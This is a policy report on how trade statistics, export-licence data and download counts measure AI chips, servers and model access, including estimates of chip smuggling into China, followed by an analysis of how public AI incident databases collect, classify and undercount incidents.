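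The practical and free-speech objections are mostly to a power to refuse transfers, while the case for a category is mainly that it would provide information. BIS could require a notice without requiring a licence. It has used a similar approach for some less powerful chips. Exporters notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping them to China, and BIS can review the risk. For weights, a company could report the model, the country, the recipient and the storage site, and published models could stay exempt.

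The paperwork would be manageable. GovAI forecasts at most 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If every one were closed and its developer stored it in ten countries, BIS would receive about 1,500 notices in total. Officials would learn from the notices where developers had knowingly put their most valuable files, which no US export record now shows. The notices would not reveal thefts or deliberate evasion, or cover foreign use of models that stay in the United States.

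## What trade statistics show about AI chips, servers and model access

Trade statistics cover AI hardware much better than AI models. Customs offices record most legal shipments of servers, but under product codes that also include ordinary computers. When someone abroad pays to use a model, statistical agencies count the payment under computer services, along with web hosting and office software. Free downloads of models don't appear in trade statistics.

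### How customs data are made

Statistical agencies compile trade figures from the declarations that traders file when goods cross a border. According to the website AI Analytics, each published US record gives the monthly total for one product code, one partner country and one port or customs district. The partner country is the country of origin for imports and the destination for exports, which matters when comparing two countries' figures.

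Nearly all trading nations use the same first six digits of the product code. These digits come from the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization maintains. Countries can add further digits of their own. Four HS codes hold most AI chips and servers, and the US tariff schedule contains all four:

| HS code | What it covers | AI example | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
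| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers sold as separate chips | A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training | Chips for phones, cars and washing machines |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories for computers | A graphics card | Computer cases and ordinary circuit boards |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | A baseboard that connects several AI chips | Adapters and control units |
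| 8471.50 | Processing units | A complete AI server | Servers for websites and office files |

The AI examples for the last three codes come from de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. These Federal Reserve economists use the three codes to measure AI-related trade and find that it reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. They acknowledge that the measure includes some goods unrelated to AI and omits some related ones. It may also count the same chip twice, for instance when a board goes from Taiwan to Mexico and then enters the US inside a finished server.

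Totals depend heavily on which codes a researcher counts. The three codes made up about 2% of world goods trade in 2025, while a World Trade Organization list of roughly 100 AI-related products covers about 15%. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes and classed 23% of US imports as AI-related. The broader lists include raw silicon and chip-making machines, so they are better for studying the economic effects of AI than for counting AI chips.

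### Why customs codes don't match export-control codes

HS codes mostly classify products by type, while US export controls on AI chips depend on performance. ECCN 3A090 covers chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and some slower chips with high performance for their area. An H100's total processing performance is about 15,800 (989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits). ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain chips above the main limits in 3A090.

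A server with eight H100s and a server that runs a company's email can have the same HS code but different export-control codes (ECCNs). US exporters also put the ECCN on many of their declarations, so the government can tell the two apart, but the published monthly statistics don't include the ECCN.

AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones, so researchers can sometimes use the average price to tell them apart. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each. If a country's server imports averaged that much in a month, they would almost certainly be mainly AI hardware. But a few AI servers among thousands of cheap machines may not raise the average noticeably, and the method doesn't work if the trader declared a false value.

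### Finer codes and the 2028 revision

The US has a ten-digit code for GPUs, 8542.31.0040. De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under this code were far below what they would expect from the number of chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. Most GPUs probably reach the US already mounted on cards or inside servers, and customs officers classify the whole card or server. The GPU code therefore misses most of the trade in GPUs.

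A code for servers that contain advanced chips would be more useful, and the US could create one without waiting for an international agreement. For example, officials split one ten-digit code for vegetable oils into four in July 2026, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). Customs rules can also refer to performance, as a US tariff introduced in January 2026 does by applying to a narrow group of AI chips defined by processing performance and memory bandwidth.

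The next revision of the HS takes effect on 1 January 2028. It adds 428 six-digit codes and deletes 172, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*. If any of the new codes separates AI hardware from other computers, it will cover only trade from 2028 onwards. Researchers would also have to match the old and new codes to follow a trend across the change.

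### Comparing two countries' records

A shipment between two countries should appear twice in official data, once as an export and once as an import. Economists call the two figures *mirror statistics*. If China recorded many more servers arriving from a country than that country recorded sending to China, smuggling might explain some of the difference, but so might ordinary differences in how the two countries keep records.

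Trade from Taiwan to the US shows how large these ordinary differences can be. Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) gives both countries' figures for July 2025:

| HS code | Imports recorded by the US | Exports recorded by Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $8.94 billion | $3.86 billion |
| 8471.80 | $1.02 billion | $4.63 billion |
| 8473.30 | $2.96 billion | $4.79 billion |
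| Total | $12.92 billion | $13.28 billion |

The totals differ by only 3%, but the American figure for servers under code 8471.50 is $5.1 billion higher. The two countries evidently gave many of the same goods different codes.

Figures for a single month can also be misleading. In January 2025 the US recorded 38% more of this trade than Taiwan, and in February Taiwan recorded 39% more than the US. Goods that left in one month and arrived in the next probably explain part of the swing. From January to July the two totals were $59.4 billion and $61.5 billion, a difference of less than 4%.

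### The gap between Malaysia and China

The records for servers going from Malaysia to China are much further apart. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says the pattern is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Differences in valuation explain little of the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. Even if those costs added 10%, which is a lot for such expensive goods, Malaysia's figure would rise only from $0.60 billion to $0.66 billion. Dealers' markups could matter more. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), resale prices for smuggled chips are up to twice the manufacturer's price. But doubling Malaysia's figure would still leave a gap of $2.6 billion.

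Timing doesn't explain much either. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so goods in transit at the start or end of the two years would probably account for a few hundred million dollars at most.

Re-exports could explain much more. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Malaysia records exports by their last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and sells it to a dealer in Singapore, who resells it to a Chinese company, China would record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. Malaysia has enough server factories for this to matter. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks there since 2023, and that a newer Super Micro plant can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

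The same rule affects smuggled goods. If someone diverted a Taiwanese server through Malaysia and the Chinese importer declared its origin correctly, China would record it as coming from Taiwan, so the shipment would not add to the gap between Malaysia's and China's trade figures.

Differences in product codes are the other serious possibility, since they moved billions of dollars between categories in the trade from Taiwan to the US. A researcher could test this by adding the neighbouring codes on both sides. They could test for re-exports by looking for matching Malaysian exports to Singapore and Hong Kong.

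Smuggling would still produce a gap in this direction, because a smuggler has a strong reason to hide the goods from Malaysian officials, while the Chinese importer has less reason to misdescribe chips that are legal to sell in China. The gap is too large for valuation and timing to explain, and it justifies an investigation. But $3.2 billion is a poor estimate of the amount smuggled, because it may include lawful re-exports and ordinary servers, and it leaves out any goods that traders misdeclared at both ends.

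### False declarations

Malaysia has required permits since 2025 for exporting or transshipping advanced AI chips of US origin. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that on 5 June 2026 officers found 72 AI servers declared as "computer components" in the airport's free trade zone. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the 30 servers seized in October were described as "electric components". Customs officials linked both shipments to a syndicate they believe was behind five smuggling attempts.

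If officers had not inspected these shipments, the servers might have entered the statistics under the wrong product code, or not at all if Malaysia had treated them as goods in transit. Either would be a reporting gap, because the servers are covered by the permit rule and have a correct customs code.

A declaration can also describe the goods correctly but be wrong about who will use them. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Super Micro about the final users of servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips that the US bans from sale in China. In a case like this, the product code, value and first destination could all have been accurate, so trade statistics would not reveal the deception.

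The largest US case also involves an intermediate buyer. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Super Micro, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a company that was passing them on to China. They specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI, which includes the case in its estimate, infers from other passages in the indictment that prosecutors think at least half of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

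Serial numbers have been more informative than customs records in at least one case. After a rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips was found in a Shanghai data centre, its Taiwanese assembler, Gigabyte, traced it to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained every export permit it needed and had made the buyer agree not to resell it to restricted places. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) also reports that Malaysia's trade minister then urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. The minister apparently could not get a full list from Malaysia's own records.

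### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers have tried to estimate how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. Chips differ greatly in speed, so some estimates use *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same total computing speed.

CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, estimated the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI published an estimate in April 2026, and in September the research group C4ADS (2026) published a much narrower count of documented cases.

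| Source | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | A count, so no range |

Epoch AI combined two estimates. One starts with the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The result is about 530,000.

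The other estimate starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, estimated at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each one handles per year, estimated at roughly 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which brings the total to about 700,000 chips.

The estimate based on known cases depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators find. If they have found 200,000 H100-equivalents that reached China, the true total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

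These estimates share source material, which weakens their agreement as evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. Epoch AI's two calculations also share several cases. A mistake in the early reporting about Chinese sellers could therefore affect all three estimates.

C4ADS counted only shipments it could identify in trade records, mostly GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The count is good evidence that diversion happens but a poor measure of its scale, since the sum in the Super Micro indictment is more than 180 times C4ADS's total.

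The Malaysian trade gap provides a rough check on Epoch AI's central estimate. In Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, each $1 billion of servers contains about 56,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the central estimate. The two figures are compatible, but some of the servers behind the gap may also appear in the known cases.

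Even the low end of Epoch AI's range matters for export controls. Public smuggling allegations cover roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI says is comparable to a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or made itself. At the high end, China would have obtained most of its AI computing power through smuggling.

### Nvidia's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He said Nvidia had complied with US export controls and had not knowingly diverted its products. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, he explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centres and cloud providers.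 He said the smuggling happened several sales later.

Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large amounts of Nvidia hardware. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. The Justice Department is also investigating.

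According to news reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage or at sites that the inventory missed, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none. Finding this gap required both import records and a physical count.

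Huang's admission is important because Nvidia knows more about its supply chain than any outside researcher. But his reported testimony didn't estimate how many chips are missing, so it doesn't help much in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that he also said Nvidia would use tracking software to curb smuggling.

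### What the US publishes about export licences

Licence applications contain much of the detail that customs statistics lack, but the public sees mostly totals. BIS's annual reports to Congress give the number of applications and how many it approved, denied or returned without a decision. BIS has also published summaries of licensed trade with some countries, including China, but it does not routinely name the buyers.

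Approvals are also a poor measure of exports. A company that receives a licence for 10,000 chips may ship 3,000, or none if the customer's own government objects.

Congress asked for more detail in the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which became law in August 2025. The Act requires an annual report to several congressional committees on licence applications for exports to companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, but only if the companies are on US lists of restricted parties. The report must include the items, their estimated value, the intended users and BIS's decisions.

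The first report was due by August 2026, but no public version appears to exist as of early December. The law lets the government keep everything except the overall statistics confidential, so the committees may have received a report that the public has not seen. Even a complete report would leave out licences to sell AI chips to Chinese companies that are not on the lists.

### Model access as a service

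Customs records do not cover payments for using AI models. Statistical agencies measure trade in services mainly by surveying companies about their foreign sales and purchases, and they classify the answers using categories from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) balance-of-payments manual. The *balance of payments* is a country's record of its transactions with the rest of the world.

The manual's rules for software give a fairly clear idea of where AI payments belong:

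| Transaction | Usual category |
|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Computer services |
| Payment for each request sent to a model over the internet | Computer services |
| Rental of AI chips in a foreign data centre | Computer services |
| Licence to run a model on the customer's own servers | Computer services |
| Licence to copy a model and distribute it to others | Charges for the use of intellectual property |
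| Sale of all rights to a model | Computer services |
| Free download | None |

Trade statistics count purchases of AI as computer services, along with web hosting, data storage, accounting software and programming. If a country's imports of computer services rose by $1 billion, it would be unclear from that figure whether its companies had bought AI or moved their email to a foreign provider. Figures for computer services also don't show how many AI chips Chinese companies rent abroad, although US export rules now depend partly on that number.

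The IMF released the seventh edition of its balance of payments manual in 2025, and countries are due to adopt it around the end of the decade. It still has no main category for trade in AI services. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the related standard for measuring a country's whole economy, recommends showing AI separately within software. That could show how much a country's companies invest in AI software, but not which foreign models they pay to use.

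### A French customer with an Irish bill

The country on the invoice may not be the country that developed the model. Suppose a French company pays €100,000 a year to use an American developer's model, and the developer's Irish subsidiary sends the bill. The subsidiary pays its US parent €70,000 for the right to distribute the model in Europe, and pays a Swedish data centre €20,000 to run it. The remaining €10,000 is profit. (All these figures are invented, and the example ignores tax and other costs.)

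| Payment | Amount | What the statistics record |
|---|---|---|
| France to Ireland | €100,000 | Irish export of computer services |
| Ireland to the US | €70,000 | US charge for the use of intellectual property |
| Ireland to Sweden | €20,000 | Swedish export of computer services |
| Subsidiary's profit | €10,000 | Investment income of the US parent |

The French statistics show the company buying a computer service from Ireland, and the US statistics include a payment from Ireland for intellectual property. Neither country records any trade between France and the US, even though a French company depends on an American model. The three service payments total €190,000, so adding up every country's exports would nearly double the value of the sale.

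The result also depends on the contracts. If the US parent ran the model itself and charged the subsidiary for that work, most or all of the €70,000 would be recorded as computer services. A change in the company's tax planning could therefore look like a fall in American exports of intellectual property, even though the French customer buys the same thing.

To find out how much France depends on American AI, a French regulator would have to ask companies which models they use or ask developers for sales by customer location.

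### Counting free downloads

When a developer publishes a model's weights for free, there is no sale to record. The nearest substitute is the download count on a site such as Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models.

Hugging Face counts requests to its servers for certain files in a model's folder, often a small settings file. This prevents one download of a model with 100 files from counting as 100 downloads, but a program can add to the count without fetching the weights. A software company whose automatic tests request the settings file 100 times a day adds 3,000 downloads a month, while a company that downloads the model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one.

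Download counts also miss copies. Users often compress a popular model and publish the smaller version under their own name, where its downloads are counted separately. Others get the weights from a different site. The public counts don't separate downloads by country either, so they can't serve as even a rough export figure.

Download counts are more useful for comparing similar models on the same site over the same period. If one model has 50 times as many downloads as another, more people are probably using it. A regulator could learn more if hosting sites published totals by country and separated full downloads of the weights from requests for small files. Users who hide their location would still appear under the wrong country.

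## How public databases of AI incidents are built and what they miss

Most public records of AI incidents start with a news story, unlike customs and licensing records, which start with a form that a company has to file. Four databases collect or analyse these stories: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. They hold thousands of incidents, but their totals are a poor guide to how often AI causes harm.

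### One event's path through the AI Incident Database

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case, and the motion reportedly contained errors generated by AI. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists this as Incident 1558. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses it to illustrate several rules that the database's editors follow.

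The process starts when someone submits a source, usually a news article. Anyone can do this. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most contributors send in articles they come across, although some also search for cases or set up keyword alerts.

An editor stores the article as a piece of evidence, called a *report*, and checks whether the database already has an incident record for the same event. If it doesn't, the editor has to decide whether the event qualifies. AIID defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The editor therefore needs a specific event, an identifiable use of AI and adequate evidence. It must also be likely that the harm wouldn't have happened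 in much the same way without the AI. The bankruptcy motion qualifies because the errors reached a court and burdened the people involved in the case. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, editors would normally have left the event out.

The editor then creates the incident record, with a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor dates the incident to the day of the harmful event, which here is the day the firm filed the motion. Editors use the date of a later lawsuit or article only if they can't establish the original date. The editor tags the firm as the user of the AI system and the parties to the case as the people harmed. If no source names the AI tool, the editor leaves out its developer instead of guessing.

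Later articles about the same event become additional reports on the same record. Ten articles about the motion, or a court sanction months later, would still count as one incident. Editors record what the sources allege and don't investigate whether it is true.

The last step is classification, and volunteers and researchers have applied detailed schemes to only some of the records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels for the type of harm and 188 for technical causes. Researchers at MIT have since automated the classification.

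### How the four databases differ

| Database | What it counts | Where entries come from | How entries are chosen or labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Events in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did | Submissions from anyone, mostly news articles | Editors decide |
| OECD monitor | Groups of news articles about an actual or potential harm | An automated news feed | Language models decide |
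| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies related to AI | Submissions from anyone | Reviewers check submissions before publication |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | The AI Incident Database | Language models label each incident's type, cause and severity |

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Its scope is wider because it includes controversies, such as the one over how Adobe trained its Firefly image model. In May 2024 AIAAIC had 905 entries and AIID had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The wider scope probably explains some of that difference.

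OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automatic system. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If one article in a group describes actual harm and two describe only potential harm, the event counts as a hazard.

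This method produces many duplicates. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases of self-harm linked to chatbots and found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, four individual cases remained. Other topics may have fewer duplicates, but the example shows why the OECD monitor's total of 9,218 incidents in spring 2026 isn't comparable with AIID's 1,460.

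### Why the counts are rising

AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Stanford HAI. The annual total had stayed below 100 until 2022. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents involving malicious use, such as scams, have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

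There is no settled total for 2026 yet, but the AI Incident Database (AIID) numbers incidents in the order that editors add them, so the numbers show how fast the database is growing. The table combines Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) and posts of February and August 2026 with the highest incident number on the AIID front page in mid-November. For February to April, it uses the incident numbers that fall between those covered by two of the posts.

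| When editors added the incidents | Incident numbers | Additions | Additions per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | 60 |

Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents that happened in 2025. Editors added 467 incidents between February and mid-November 2026, but many of those happened in earlier years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Of the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592, 47 have dates before 2026, including 37 in 2025. Editors added those 37 after Stanford HAI published its count, so the total for 2025 should now be about 400 or higher. The total for 2026 will probably keep growing for years too.

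The rise has at least four possible causes: more people using AI, AI causing more harm, more press coverage, and changes in how the databases collect cases.

Growth in AI use could explain the whole increase in AIID's count. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. If growth was steady within each year, the average rose from 220 million in 2024 to 575 million in 2025, a factor of 2.6. AIID's count grew by a factor of only 1.55. ChatGPT use is a rough proxy for use of all the systems AIID covers, which also include driverless cars and facial recognition.

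Total harm can rise even if each use of AI becomes safer. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm included a chatbot response that encouraged or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
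| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

The number of incidents rose sixfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. They may also overstate the number of harmful conversations, since OpenAI tested its models' responses on deliberately challenging ones. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use grew while harm per use fell at only 59%. Still, the example shows that a count of incidents can mislead readers even about whether a risk is rising or falling.

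A survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey provides evidence that doesn't depend on journalists. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of the organisations surveyed reported AI incidents. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents therefore seem to have become more frequent at affected organisations, though they may also have been using AI more.

Daniel Atherton, the AIID editor, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD notes that media coverage of incidents has recently grown, though more slowly than AI news overall. With more journalists covering AI, more incidents probably come to light, but nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

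In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older software with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries. Differences between data from before and after that date may partly reflect the new method. AIID's count also depends on what its editors decide to research. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton, one of the editors, to search local coverage for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how common the harm is.

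The evidence suggests that total harm from AI rose in 2025, probably in large part because people used AI much more. The incident counts don't show whether AI became more dangerous to use, because they don't account for the amount of use. Suppose one company's chatbot has 100 million users and 20 recorded incidents, and another's has 10 million users and 10 incidents. The second chatbot has half as many incidents but five times as many per user. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to compare safety using AIID's counts unless they have a defensible measure of use.

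### What never reaches a database

Before a harm appears in a public database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the disclosure, and the case has to fit its definition. Losses compound over these six steps. If 70% of the remaining cases passed each step, only about 12% would reach the database.

**Languages and countries.** AIID's coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible events, according to Stanford HAI. The search in Kosovo shows that a database can miss many locally reported cases until an editor looks for them. The OECD's multilingual news feed should find more of these cases, but only those that news outlets cover. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The harm is spread across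 many people, nobody can afford to challenge it, and the company may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

**Harms inside companies.** Companies often know more about their systems' failures than anyone else. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a written record of harm can become evidence against a company in court. Many companies therefore log complaints and software faults without calling them incidents. This could hide many incidents. If the survey's 8% rate held for 10,000 organisations worldwide, 800 of them would have had at least one incident in 2025, more than twice AIID's original total for that year. However, the surveyed organisations may not be typical, and some of their incidents may have been minor.

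If a company pays a customer a settlement before anyone files a lawsuit, and both agree to keep quiet, there may be no article or court document for a database to collect. There appears to be no estimate of how often this happens.

The AI Incident Database counts a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This rule keeps out routine safety stops, but also cases that could show engineers which safeguards work. Journalists probably hear about very few near misses of either kind.

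Each record also adds one to the total, however many people it covers. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 is a crash in Japan in which a driverless bus hit a stone wall and nobody was injured.

### Estimating the total from two lists

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate how many cases nobody recorded. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

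Researchers can do the same with two lists of incidents. Suppose one list has 300 events, another has 200, and 60 events are on both. The longer list then contains 60 of the shorter list's 200 events, or 30%. If the shorter list is a fair sample of all incidents, the longer one should contain 30% of all incidents too:

estimated total = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two lists contain 440 different events (300 + 200 − 60), or 44% of the estimated total.

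The method assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the second list. That is probably false for AI databases. Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same sources. Suppose 2,000 incidents happened, newspapers covered 1,000 of them, and both lists took their events at random from those 1,000. The expected overlap would still be 60 and the estimate would still be 1,000, but that estimate would cover only the incidents in the news. The 440 known events would be only 22% of the true total.

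Missed matches and duplicate entries can inflate the estimate. If researchers recognised only 40 of the 60 shared events, the estimate would rise to 1,500. If 60 of the 300 entries on the longer list were duplicates of entries found only on that list, the correct estimate would be 240 × 200 ÷ 60, or 800. Researchers would therefore have to clean the OECD's data before using it.

No published study appears to have measured the overlap between AI incident databases or used it to estimate the total number of incidents. Some of the databases take incidents directly from others. *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) lists AIAAIC as one of AIID's largest contributors, with 25 submissions, or about 4%. The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from AIID, so comparing the two would reveal nothing about missing cases.

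Aviation researchers have had the same problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a plan to estimate unrecorded accidents by comparing a new dataset with two existing ones. The researchers abandoned the plan because their dataset already included records from the other two. A better test for AI would compare news-based incident records with records that don't rely on journalists, such as insurance claims for the same kind of event.

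### What the missing details prevent a regulator from learning

Even when an incident is in a database, the record may lack facts a regulator needs. More than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth. Scams are a common example. A victim may know that a fake video appeared on Facebook, but not which company's software produced it. The regulator then can't tell which developer to question, or whether one product is responsible for a large share of the scams.

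The model's version matters because developers often change a product without changing its name. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT's default model gave a desirable response in about 40% of difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025. The share was about 80% in August and September and 92% from October. If an incident is recorded only as "ChatGPT, 2025", a regulator can't tell whether it involved a fault that OpenAI has since reduced.

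Causes are often the hardest details to find. Paeth and colleagues note that news reports sometimes group several crashes involving the same type of vehicle without giving the technical details that would distinguish them. Without those details, a regulator can't decide whether to require a software change or limit where people may use the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites criticism that AIID's reliance on the media limits what people can learn about implementation failures. Companies have better information, but Paeth and colleagues warn that it can also be incomplete, for example if a system didn't keep adequate logs. Mandatory reporting would therefore still leave some causes unknown.

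The severity of incidents is often unclear too, so a regulator can't tell whether a rise from 233 to 362 incidents means more deaths or more embarrassing errors, and can't decide which cases to investigate first.

### How well MIT's classifier agrees with experts

The MIT tracker uses language models to estimate severity and other missing classifications from AIID's reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts and eight models classified the same 10 incidents. The experts worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The researchers compared the models' answers with these labels.

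The experts' separate severity ratings had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts agreed more on the risk level under the EU AI Act, at 0.56, but four of the eight models did worse than chance on that question. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement with each other on all five classification schemes. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

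This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds because the researchers used the same 10 incidents to improve the instructions and to measure the result. They plan to use a larger sample and set some incidents aside for later checks.

The comparison with the experts also favours the models. Suppose two experts agree on 7 of 10 incidents and settle the other 3 by choosing one of their original answers. On average, each expert will match the final labels on 8.5 incidents. A model could match only 7, which equals the experts' agreement with each other, and still be less accurate than the average expert.

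The classifier is useful for sorting large numbers of incidents and finding similar cases. MIT advises users to treat its trends as indicative and check them with further analysis. A regulator should have a person read the reports before acting on a severity rating.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD monitor already uses some fields from the common reporting framework, the OECD's shared format for incident reports. These fields include the country, industry and people affected. A language model fills them in from three articles about the event, so it can't reliably supply a model version or technical cause that the articles leave out.

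The framework could be more useful for collecting information directly. Unlike AIID and AIAAIC, the monitor did not accept public submissions when *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) compared them. The OECD is developing a submission process based on the framework and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources could reveal incidents that journalists missed and provide better evidence about their causes. If several databases used the same fields, researchers could match entries more easily and measure how much the databases overlap.

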